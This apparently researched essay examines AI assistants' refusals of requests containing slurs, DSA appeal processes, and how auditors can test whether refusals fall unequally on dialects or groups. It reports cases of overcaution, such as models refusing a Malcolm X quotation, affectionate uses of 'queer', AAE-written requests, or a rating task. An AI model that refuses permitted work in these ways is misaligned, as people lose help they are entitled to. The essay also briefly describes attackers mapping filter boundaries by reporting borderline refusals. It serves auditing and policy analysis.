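Even if a user proves that they belong to a community that has reclaimed a slur, their permission to use it might not extend to an AI assistant. A platform decides whether to keep words that a person has already written, but an assistant may have to write them itself. The assistant belongs to no such community, so it would count as an outsider under the usual rule that only members may use the slur.

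This objection is strongest when the assistant speaks in its own voice. If it greets a gay user with the f-slur, it is an outsider using a slur, no matter how the user talks to his friends. If a user explicitly asked for that kind of banter, people would reasonably disagree about whether the assistant should join in.

The objection is weaker when the assistant drafts something for the user to say. The woman in the first section will give the toast to her "favourite old queer" herself, and the guests will hear the words as hers. A speechwriter doesn't need to share a client's identity to write "we" in the client's speech. The comparison is imperfect because a speechwriter knows the client and can decline the job, whereas an assistant will produce the same text for anyone.

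An assistant treated as an outsider can still help with many requests that involve slurs. Annotators in the study by Dorn and colleagues were more tolerant of outsiders who quoted, recalled or discussed a slur, which is much of what people ask an assistant to do with slurs.

### One slur, three requests

Purpose and target aren't always easy to see. As the earlier table shows, annotators often disagreed about whom a slur was aimed at when they had only the post. But a request normally states what the user wants done with the words. The following three requests involve the f-word.

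Suppose a user pastes in a drag performer's poem about growing up gay, in which the narrator calls himself the f-word, and asks for help with the rhythm of the second verse. The user wants editing help, and the narrator aims the slur at himself. The word is already in the poem, so the assistant adds no insult by leaving it there. The right answer would be the same if the user were a straight student editing a friend's work. If the poem urged people to attack gay men, that would be clear from the text, and the author's being gay wouldn't make it safe. The assistant can therefore decide without asking who the user is. If it quietly replaced the slur with a milder word, it would not be doing the job.

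**The history of the word.** A user asks where the slur came from and how some gay men came to reclaim it. The user's identity is irrelevant because nobody is the target and the answer is equally useful to a gay teenager, a teacher and a worried parent. Earlier systems could still fail at this sort of request. In *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, Boicel (2024) describes pasting a Malcolm X quotation containing the n-word into ChatGPT in 2023. She got a content warning with no explanation, but the model discussed the same quotation when she uploaded a screenshot of it. She calls her tests "not scientific", and the product has changed a great deal since.

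How often the answer should spell out the slur may depend on the word. Chance and colleagues found signs that annotators cared more about the author's identity when the n-word appeared in a quotation, but the sample was too small for the result to be statistically significant. An assistant can explain the history of that word while writing it as "the n-word".

**A message to a neighbour.** A user asks for a text message calling Tom next door the f-word, so this time a named person will receive the slur. If the user adds that Tom complained about the noise and needs a lesson, the assistant should decline, even if the user is gay. Insiders can abuse other insiders, and even the annotators who gave insiders the most latitude objected more often when an insider aimed a slur at someone else.

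If the user gives no more context, the assistant can't tell whether this is harassment or a joke between old friends. Learning that the user is gay wouldn't settle it, because the answer depends on how Tom will take the message. The assistant could ask what the message is for. It could also write a teasing message without the slur and say that it left the word out. A real friend loses very little, since he can add the word himself, and a friendly joke is of no use to someone who wants to frighten Tom.

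## What would an appeal against a refusal look like?

The kind of appeal that platforms offer would come too late for most refusals. Someone who needs a toast for Saturday can't wait two months for a ruling. Developers can still borrow parts of the process, and they would probably help the most people by reviewing samples of wrong refusals and fixing whatever caused them. A banned user, however, needs a decision on their own account.

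### Notice, reasons, review and an outside body

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out the steps of a full appeal. Suppose Facebook deletes the birthday post and its author lives in Dublin. Article 17 requires Facebook to tell her and give a specific reason, including the rule she supposedly broke and whether software was involved in the decision. Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to Facebook free of charge, and Facebook may not let software alone decide the complaint. If she is still unhappy, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator.

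Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes the work of one such body, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, among others. The body asks the platform for the post, then judges whether the platform followed its own rules, with reference to human rights. The platform has to engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. Decisions took 65 days on average. In December 2025, a Czech photographer challenged the removal of a nude photo in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Meta restored the photo in March 2026.

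The Oversight Board has more power over a single post because Meta must carry out its decisions. But the Board has about 20 members and chooses its cases, so it helps most users only when a case leads Meta to change its rules. The case about reclaimed Arabic words did this to some extent.

### What a reversal rate measures

Platforms reverse many decisions on appeal. In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms and won 30% of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard combined the largest services' reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they fully or partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million decisions. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN.

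It's tempting to read these figures as error rates, but they cover only the decisions that somebody appealed. Imagine two groups of users and reviewers who always rule correctly:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed by mistake | 100 | 100 |
| Mistaken removals appealed | 50 | 10 |
| Correct removals appealed | 50 | 10 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 50% |
| Mistakes never corrected | 50 | 90 |

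In both groups, the platform was wrong about 10% of the removals but reversed 50% of those that users appealed. The equal reversal rates don't show that Group B permanently lost far more harmless posts. Real reviewers make mistakes too, as when one upheld the removal of the Arabic post.

Meta has published two other error figures that seem contradictory but have different denominators. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) quotes a Meta executive's estimate that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta later reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of *all content* in a quarter. Both figures could be true of the same system, and neither measures how many appeals succeed.

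The results from outside bodies need even more careful interpretation. In the second half of 2025, 85.5% of their 7,770 decisions went against the platform. Maynard suggests that the cases that get this far may be the strongest, or that platforms may review their own decisions too generously.

Default decisions are another explanation. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe can rule in the user's favor by default, and 72% of its 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026 were defaults. When its staff did see the content, they sided with the user 59% of the time. Including the defaults, the figure is 88%, close to Maynard's total for all the outside bodies. The Commission's figure for the first half of 2025 was only 52%. In June 2025, Appeals Centre Europe began to accept disputes about account bans, where platforms most often fail to send anything.

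The reviewed cases are more informative, though few. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 35 of 77 removals for hate speech and 111 of 229 for nudity or sexual activity. It also disagreed with the platform in 70% of 1,433 cases where the platform had left up a post reported as hate speech, including attacks on Roma and LGBTQ people. People who dispute a decision are not a random sample, so these percentages aren't error rates either. But they fit the earlier evidence that platforms both remove posts they should keep and keep posts they should remove.

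### Who appeals?

Very few people take a dispute to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in half a year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves.

None of these figures show which social groups appeal, but Appeals Centre Europe provides some clues. It takes disputes about posts in most EU languages, but users have to fill in its forms in one of seven. It attributes its busiest month to "strong engagement from user groups". A community with an active campaigning organization will probably win back more of its posts than one without, even if the platform treats them equally badly.

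Complaining can also be risky. The DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints, and Maynard counted 1.65 million of these suspensions in the half-year, nearly all at YouTube. Many of the complaints were presumably baseless. But if reviewers misread a dialect the same way the software does, someone who speaks it and appeals every wrongful removal will lose repeatedly, and may look like a person who files baseless complaints.

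Even a well-designed appeal may not seem fair to the person using it. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal with no appeal. No form of appeal made people rate the automated decision as fairer or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, participants often objected to automation, inconsistent enforcement or moderation in general, as well as to the decision itself. The experiment measured perceptions, so it isn't evidence against appeals that get posts restored, but it suggests that adding an appeal form won't by itself reassure many people.

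### When software hears the appeal

In September 2026 Meta closed the Facebook and Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault, a marketing worker in Toronto. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she couldn't appeal again, according to SmarterArticles, which drew on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC News. Meta said only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". She then paid $14.99 for a subscription that she believed came with human support, but she got another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had reached her limit of "support interactions".

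Nobody outside Meta knows whether the ban was a mistake. Ault suspects that someone had tried to hack her account, and Meta did not answer the reporters' questions. Either way, her appeal lacked most of the steps described above. She got a notice but no usable reason and never reached a person. The DSA's rule against fully automated decisions on complaints doesn't apply in Canada.

European users have more rights on paper, but they often can't use them against a ban. By March 2026, users had asked Appeals Centre Europe to review more than 14,000 account suspensions. More than 5,000 were eligible, but the centre had been able to examine the content in fewer than 150 cases. Platforms said they couldn't find the post that led to the ban, or sent something of little use, such as the user's profile text.

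The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) acknowledges that language models could improve appeals by giving people better explanations. The Board is now collecting public comments on how appeals against such systems should work and when a human should step in.

### Asking again

Unlike Ault, an assistant's user can ask again at once, and sometimes that is enough. In 2025 Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about their moderation. Users reported that identical requests could get different results, apparently by luck.

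Unlike a successful appeal, a successful second attempt changes nothing for anyone else. The model will refuse the next person who asks for a similar toast, and the developer may never find out about either refusal.

Persistence can also look suspicious. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safety filters among the reasons for warning an account. Ordinary rewording presumably isn't meant to count, but software may not be able to distinguish an honest user who submits four versions of a refused request from someone looking for a loophole. One Reddit user in the Chicago study was so "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" that they stopped using the tool.

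### What to put in a notice

It is easy to tell users that a model has refused but harder to tell them why, because a model's own explanation is unreliable, as the Oversight Board warns.

The system's records are a better source. If a moderation filter blocked the toast, the system has a record of which filter it was and which category it chose. Telling the woman "A filter classed this request as hateful" would give her something definite to dispute. If the greeting-card company's instructions ban slurs, the company could tell her that the restriction came from the app, even if it wants to keep the exact wording private. If the cause lies in the model's training, no such record exists, and a developer can honestly say only that the model declined and that its explanation may be wrong.

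In July 2026 the Oversight Board recommended that AI companies give users a clear notice whenever a law, a company policy or government pressure leads to a refusal or affects an answer. The notice should identify the country and the restriction. The Board also wants companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect what their models write, and to publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law.

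A company can give that kind of notice only if it knows the cause. If a model has accidentally learned to avoid criticizing Xi Jinping, the company has no policy or request to cite. To prevent such cases, the Board recommends that companies look for learned speech restrictions at every stage, from choosing the training data to testing the finished product. It also wants them to document their approach for the businesses and governments that build on their models. This could help the greeting-card company, which may not know that the word "queer" triggers refusals.

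Meta is obliged to respond to the Board's policy recommendations. Anthropic, OpenAI and the other developers can ignore them.

### A reviewer for every refusal

Suppose an assistant refuses ten million requests a day and users appeal 1% of them. Reviewing those 100,000 appeals at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours, a day's work for more than 1,000 people. That is expensive, but a large company could probably afford it.

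Time is the bigger problem. Even if a review takes only a day, most people will have reworded the request, written the text themselves or given up by the time it ends. Reversing a refusal is also harder than restoring a removed post, because the developer has to get an answer from a model that has already declined to give it, and the user may no longer need it.

Reviewing individual refusals would also intrude more on privacy than reviewing Facebook posts does. A Facebook reviewer reads a post that its author has already shown to other people. A refused request might contain a medical history or a draft letter to an abusive partner, and a reviewer may need the rest of the conversation to judge it fairly. Users could agree to share the text, but those with the most sensitive requests would be the least likely to agree, so mistaken refusals of those requests would go uncorrected.

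### Appealing an account ban

These objections are much weaker for bans. A banned user stays banned, so an appeal decided a week later is still useful, and there are far fewer bans than refusals.

OpenAI and Anthropic both let banned users appeal. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says it "may" notify users of the details and reasons when it acts against them. Users can appeal through a link in the email they receive or through an online form. For the UK, OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* gives a target of ten business days. OpenAI's report to the EU for 2024 says that a human reviews appeals against closed accounts.

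According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users log in to the closed account to reach the appeal form. Consumer-plan users banned for breaking the usage policy can still export their data. Ault could not export 20 years of Facebook memories.

Anthropic (2026) also publishes totals twice a year. The 2025 figures come from earlier editions of the same page, Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026).

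| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have banned people more carelessly, or its reviewers may have become more generous. The mix of cases could also have changed, since it bans accounts for being opened in an unsupported country as well as for what users write.

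The success rate is well below the platforms' 39%, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's bans are more accurate. About 11 million of the account bans in 2026 were never appealed. If 1% of those were mistakes, that would be 110,000 wrongful bans, more than twice as many as Anthropic overturned. The totals also don't show whether mistakes were more common for some countries, languages or topics.

### Does EU law reach refusals?

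On August 31, 2026, the EU classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The category covers search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an average of 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search feature. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties.

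Those duties don't include hearing appeals against refusals. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store material that users provide. Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, a type of hosting service that also spreads the material to the public. It's unclear where search engines belong. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that search engines are hosting services too. They also argue that ChatGPT is a hybrid of search engine and platform because it stores users' prompts and lets users share custom versions called GPTs.

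Even if regulators accepted this, the law would not fit refusals well. Article 17 deals mainly with restrictions on what a user has provided, such as hiding a post, and with the suspension of an account or service. A model that refuses is declining to write new text. A lawyer could argue that each refusal suspends part of the service, but that argument seems weak when the model has only refused to write a single toast.

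The companies don't appear to treat refusals as decisions that users can appeal. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. OpenAI's list of enforcement actions includes bans, warnings, blocked search results and limits on sharing, but not refusals. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes Claude's trained safety behaviour as applying to parts of the service outside the DSA. So the woman in Dublin has a legal right to complain if Facebook deletes her post, but probably not if ChatGPT won't write it. She can still contact OpenAI through its official contact point for EU users, which is an AI chat interface, or by phone.

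The new classification may help more with patterns of refusals than with individual ones. OpenAI will have to assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, and approved researchers will be able to request its data. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people use ChatGPT for conversation rather than search, and that the legal status of the chat function is still unsettled. They see a case for including it in the risk assessment as a related system. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI might have to find out whether ChatGPT wrongly refuses some groups more often than others.

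### Correcting the pattern

A developer could set up an appeals process without waiting for a regulator. Users would report refusals they consider wrong, and reviewers would check samples of the reports by topic and group. The developer would then change its policy or training and publish the result.

The assistant refuses to help with the toast, and the woman presses a button marked "This should have been allowed". A form shows her what she is about to share, and she deletes her friend's name. The software adds that no filter was involved, so the model itself must have declined.

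That month the developer receives 20,000 reports, 500 of them about sexual orientation. Reviewers read a random 200 of the 500 and find that the developer's policy allowed 120 of the refused requests. The share of allowed requests is about half as large in reports on other subjects. The reviewers trace many of the 120 mistaken refusals to training examples in which raters had marked "queer" as abuse regardless of who was speaking to whom.

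The policy already permits affectionate uses of the word, so the developer leaves the policy unchanged and corrects the examples. It retrains the model, then checks that the new version writes the toast and still declines to threaten Tom next door. Finally, it publishes what went wrong and how much the refusals have fallen, and sends a short note to everyone who reported a refusal.

By then the birthday is long past, so the woman gains little. The new model helps people who make similar requests later, in every product that uses it, including many who would never have complained. An appeal system would not have helped those people. Developers can correct refusals in bulk when they choose to, as Anthropic did for biology questions.

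The reviewing also needs few staff. Reading 200 reports a month on each of 50 topics, at five minutes a report, would take about 830 hours a month, or roughly five full-time jobs. It would expose much less private text than reviewing every appeal would.

Reports alone would still give a skewed picture, for the same reason reversal rates do. Confident users will report more refusals than people who blame themselves, and nobody can report a soft refusal they didn't notice. The reviewers also need a random sample of conversations that nobody reported, from users who have agreed to this. They should sort these conversations by language and by the group a request is about, rather than by guesses about who the users are, which would create the surveillance problem Chance and colleagues warned about.

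The scheme also depends on someone reading the reports. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful answers from ChatGPT. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* gives the result in its title. Those reports concerned answers that ChatGPT should have refused, and a company may use a report without replying to it. But users have little reason to keep reporting if the developer neither replies nor publishes anything.

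### People who probe the rules

People with bad intentions can also learn from notices and published corrections. An attacker could submit a series of borderline requests, report each refusal and use the responses to work out the boundary between what a filter allows and what it blocks.

The risk of explaining a refusal depends on the subject. It isn't dangerous for someone to learn that a model will write "queer" in a birthday toast. But a precise explanation of a refusal about biological weapons could really help an attacker, so that notice should name only a broad category. The developer can show the details to outside evaluators under a confidentiality agreement.

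Organized groups might also flood the system with reports to get a rule relaxed. Sampling limits the damage if reviewers judge each request against the policy, because repeating a bad argument doesn't make the request acceptable. The flood would still waste reviewers' time, and a developer may want to punish the people behind it, as YouTube does with baseless complaints. OpenAI already warns that it may act against people who misuse its complaints process. For reports of refusals, giving less weight to an unreliable reporter would be safer than suspending them, because an honest user whose dialect reviewers keep misreading would also have many failed reports.

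## How can refusals be tested for unequal errors?

To test whether an assistant wrongly refuses one group more often than another, testers can send it pairs of acceptable requests that differ only in dialect, or only in the group named, and compare the refusal rates. This avoids the skew in user reports. Too few prompts, a clumsy translation or a biased way of counting refusals can easily spoil the result. People who audited platform moderation had already run into most of these problems.

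### What outsiders could learn from Perspective

For almost a decade, Perspective was probably the easiest moderation system to audit. Jigsaw gave approved researchers free access and published some of its data and its own tests for bias. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 evaluated it, and most of the others used it to measure things such as how toxic a language model's replies were.

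Outsiders could measure Perspective's disparities but not explain them, because Jigsaw didn't document who its annotators were or how they had worked. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the tool flagged too much AAE because of the annotators, their instructions or the comments they were shown.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a popular collection of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Anyone who compared scores from different years could have mistaken a change in the scoring tool for a change in the language models.

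Perspective closes on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with switching to another. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive provides a fixed baseline for comparing new systems on those texts, but it can't provide scores for new ones. The team also found no replacement with both a record of its versions and a clear definition of what it measures. OpenAI, for example, can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the service's name.

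### Five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted both missed hate speech and wrongful flags. On statements from ToxiGen, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Google's service wrongly flagged 39.1% and missed 35.5%. An audit needs both counts, because Perspective would have looked almost perfect on wrongful flags alone.

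The threshold was part of Perspective's problem. Perspective scored a hateful statement above a harmless one about 83% of the time, so a site could have caught more of the hate by lowering the threshold, but it would also have wrongly flagged more harmless statements.

Some of the gaps between groups were very large. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jews as toxic, but 200 of the 400 were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of them. The researchers also swapped identity words in otherwise identical sentences. Replacing the majority group's word with "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average. Jigsaw's researchers had described the same error seven years earlier.

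The audit ended in recommendations, such as better guidance on setting thresholds, which no provider had to follow.

### Auditors with inside access

Facebook let outside auditors work with its staff, and *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (2020) led to specific changes. Facebook rewrote its guidance to make clearer that users may quote hate speech to condemn it, and reported fewer wrongful removals as a result. It also clarified when people may use a slur about themselves, and gave reviewers a tool that highlights possible slurs and lists their other meanings. The audit gives no error rates, so it's hard to say how much these changes helped. The following year, three of the five reviewers who judged the Arabic post about reclaimed words still got it wrong.

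The auditors learned much less about Facebook's software. The company had a tool, Fairness Flow, that compares a model's accuracy across groups, but it was voluntary and teams had used it only a limited number of times. The auditors wanted such tests to be mandatory. They couldn't judge whether the tool worked, partly because they never got full access to its details.

Article 37 of the EU's DSA now requires the largest platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year (DSA Observatory, *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, 2025). Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed the first 19 reports. On the duty to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, the auditors mostly checked whether a company had documented a process. For Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress, they withheld an opinion because the European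 Commission was already investigating.

Only X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on these duties. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating X. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) reports that negative opinions across all duties fell from 11% to 6% in a year. KPMG, itself one of the auditing firms, calls this a steady improvement, but the drop is hard to interpret because a company can also get fewer negative opinions by changing its auditor.

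Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, trace the weakness to methods borrowed from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. These methods suit a ledger, which stays the same unless someone changes it, better than software that responds differently to each user. The researchers want auditors to simulate users and record what the system does. They studied audits of recommendations, advertising and the protection of minors, not wrongful removals, but their remedy applies to refusals too.

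Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT's search function now falls under the same audit requirement. If its auditors work like the first ones, they could confirm that OpenAI has a procedure for assessing discrimination but never send ChatGPT a request in AAE.

### Writing the requests

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant wrongly refuses people who write in AAE. She collects requests that the developer's published policy clearly allows and notes the rule that allows each one. Two other people check her judgment without knowing which dialect the user will write in.

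Checking the auditor's own labels by hand is tedious but important. When Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues read a sample of the services' supposed false positives, they judged that between 2% and 13% of them, depending on the service, were hateful after all. They were unsure about another 9% to 17%. Labels this unreliable could hide a small gap in error rates between groups or create a false one.

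The requests should include some that an assistant might plausibly refuse, such as questions about medicines, household chemicals or insults between friends. Harmless requests, such as one for a pancake recipe, are almost never refused in any dialect, so they would reveal little about unequal errors. But if the tester keeps only requests that a model has refused before, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-3.5, the refusal rates will be a poor guide to everyday use.

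Native speakers of AAE should write or rewrite the requests, and other native speakers should check that the AAE and mainstream English versions mean the same thing and sound natural. Half of the requests should be written in AAE first and the other half in mainstream English first, so that the awkwardness of translation doesn't all fall on one dialect. Each request also needs its own wording, whereas Haq and Saldías reused a single AAE instruction throughout their test.

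To test whether refusals vary with the group a request is *about*, she can swap identity words instead. The swap must not change the risk, which is hard because a joke about a Jewish banker draws on a stereotype that a joke about a Methodist banker doesn't. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues used neutral word pairs and mostly short, explicit sentences to reduce this problem.

A tester who uses an existing collection instead of matched prompts has to account for the mix of harmful and harmless text, which may differ between groups. Suppose a model refuses 50% of hateful statements and 5% of harmless ones for every group. If 60% of the statements about one group are hateful and 40% of those about another, the overall refusal rates will be 32% and 23%, even though the model treats both groups alike. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by recalculating each group's rate using the same mix for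 every group. The correction in their data was as large as 1.2 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.2 for Teuken, a European model. Corrections of that size would be enough to create or erase a gap between refusal rates of 4% and 2%.

### Counting the replies

The auditor sorts the replies into open refusals, soft refusals, partial compliance and full answers, and reports each share separately, because a single total would hide which kinds of reply differ between groups. For example, an assistant could openly refuse AAE speakers no more often than other users but give them twice as many evasive replies.

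Software usually sorts responses into refusals and answers, and its mistakes can distort the comparison. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 2% of requests in both mainstream English and AAE. The software recognizes 95% of refusals in either dialect, but it also mistakes some ordinary answers for refusals. Because assistants sometimes answer in the user's dialect, it makes this mistake with 1% of answers to mainstream English requests and 3% of answers to AAE requests. The measured refusal rates will be about 2.9% and 4.8%, a gap caused entirely by the software.

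People who know the dialect should therefore label a random sample of replies in each version, including replies that the software did not count as refusals. If the software does worse on one dialect, the auditor can correct the refusal rates or have people label every reply.

An AI model used to judge other models' replies may also refuse. According to Lantern's AI-generated summary of *Dual Standards*, a 2026 study, Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked every attempt to use it for rating replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed the task.

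The auditor also needs a second set of matched requests that the policy forbids, to measure harmful compliance. If the assistant refuses more of both the acceptable and the unacceptable AAE requests, it is probably stricter with the dialect, and the developer could try making it more lenient. If it refuses more of the acceptable requests but fewer of the unacceptable ones, it probably understands AAE poorly. It then needs better training data, because making it more lenient would let through even more harmful requests.

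### How many prompts?

Suppose the assistant really refuses 4% of acceptable requests in AAE and 2% in mainstream English. With 100 requests in each dialect, the auditor would expect four refusals and two, and chance often produces a difference that small. The usual formula for the number of prompts per group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the rates are equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. For rates of 4% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts in each dialect.

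The number rises quickly as refusals become rarer, even if one group's rate is always twice the other's:

| True refusal rates | Prompts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 8% and 4% | 550 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | 11,700 |

So a test that was large enough for an older, more cautious model may be too small for its successor. Finding "no significant difference" with 200 prompts is nearly worthless at these rates.

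The formula assumes two unrelated sets of prompts. Matched pairs can be more efficient because they cancel out differences between topics. If the assistant also refused the AAE version of every request it refused in mainstream English, about 390 pairs would be enough. If refusals of the two versions were unrelated, she would still need about 1,140. She won't know which case is closer to the truth until she has some results, so it is sensible to plan for 1,140.

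The requests have to be different from one another. Assistants vary their replies, so it makes sense to send each prompt several times, but sending one prompt 1,140 times would show only how the assistant treats that prompt. That prompt might happen to contain a word the model misreads, or be about a topic it never refuses.

Statisticians measure this overlap with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if repeats of a prompt are no more alike than replies to different prompts, and 1 if they always agree. With *m* repeats of each prompt, the total number of replies is worth only this many independent ones:

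total replies ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

If the auditor sends 114 prompts ten times each, she gets 1,140 replies. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.8, they provide as much information as 1,140 ÷ 8.2, or about 139, independent replies. The repeats still help because they reveal requests that the assistant refuses only sometimes, but she should average the results for each prompt before comparing dialects. The Oversight Board's estimate was so uncertain for the same reason, since its thousands of responses came from only ten countries.

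Testing many groups at once requires more prompts per group. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. A tester can lower that to roughly 5% by using a 0.5% significance level for each comparison instead of 5%, which raises the number of prompts from 1,140 to about 1,930 per group.

This testing is inexpensive by the standards of the field. Sending both requests in each of the 1,140 pairs five times produces 11,400 replies, a tiny fraction of the number of queries in *Lost in Moderation*. Paying people to write and check the requests would probably cost more than running them.

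### Testing what people use

Researchers usually test a model through its programming interface, which is cheap and easy to automate. But a consumer app can add filters, hidden instructions, stored memories and a fallback to a weaker model, and any of these can change who gets help. The auditor should run at least part of the test in the app, using new accounts with memory switched off, then repeat some of it with a stored profile. If the app passes a blocked request to a weaker model, she should count that reply separately, because the user got an answer but perhaps a worse one.

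Automated use may break an app's terms or look like an attack, and the developer could close the tester's accounts. An agreement with the developer would avoid this, but it would also warn the developer that a test was coming. Perhaps the best arrangement is permission to test at any time during the year.

She should record the date, the settings and the exact model version, and rerun the test after every update. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues repeated two of their experiments a few months later and got consistent results, but the history of Perspective shows that consistency isn't guaranteed.

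Some of the test prompts should stay secret, because a developer that has them can train on similar sentences without fixing the wider problem, as the audit of OpenAI's filter by Proebsting and colleagues showed.

### Three kinds of equality

Even with perfect data, people can disagree about which rates should be equal. Three demands all sound reasonable:

- the same false positive rate for each group, so that honest users face the same risk of a refusal;
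- the same miss rate, which is the share of unacceptable requests that get through;
- equally calibrated scores, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation in either group.

A system that makes mistakes generally can't meet all three if the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of unacceptable requests. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version of this for risk scores in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved a closely related result for yes-or-no decisions at about the same time.

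In an invented example, two groups send 1,000 requests each, and a filter has the same false positive rate and miss rate for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable requests | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly refused | 160 | 80 |
| Wrongly refused | 40 | 45 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of refusals that were correct | 80% | 64% |

A refusal is less reliable evidence against a member of Group B, because Group B sends fewer unacceptable requests. This would matter if the developer counted refusals when deciding whom to ban.

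The developer could try to make refusals equally reliable. Let *b* be the base rate, *v* the share of refusals that are correct and *m* the miss rate. Then:

false positive rate = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × (1 − *m*)

With *v* at 80% and *m* at 20% for both groups, the false positive rate has to be 5% for Group A and 2.2% for Group B. Harmless requests from Group A would then be more than twice as likely to be refused as those from Group B.

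For refusals, I would prioritize the false positive rate and the miss rate, because an honest user needs to know how likely the assistant is to turn them away. Calibration matters more when the company uses the scores to penalize someone, such as with a ban.

Matched prompts avoid much of this conflict. Both versions of the test contain the same requests, so their base rates are equal, and any gap in error rates needs an explanation other than different base rates.

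### Identical treatment or equal impact?

Matched prompts test for identical treatment, the principle that the same request should get the same answer whoever sends it. Few people would object to this principle, and an auditor can test it without learning any real user's race or religion. Facebook's auditors noted that most methods of measuring bias require a company to collect or estimate such facts about its users, and that experts hadn't agreed on when a company should do so.

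But a model can treat every user identically and still fail one group. If it refuses every question about recovering from gender-transition surgery, a test that varies only the user will show no gap, although the refusals hurt transgender people most. Tests that swap identity words can also miss bias. Google's service had an extremely high false positive rate for text about Muslims, but swapping in Muslim identity words did not reveal the large bias the researchers expected. They suspect that other words, such as "Islam", triggered the flags.

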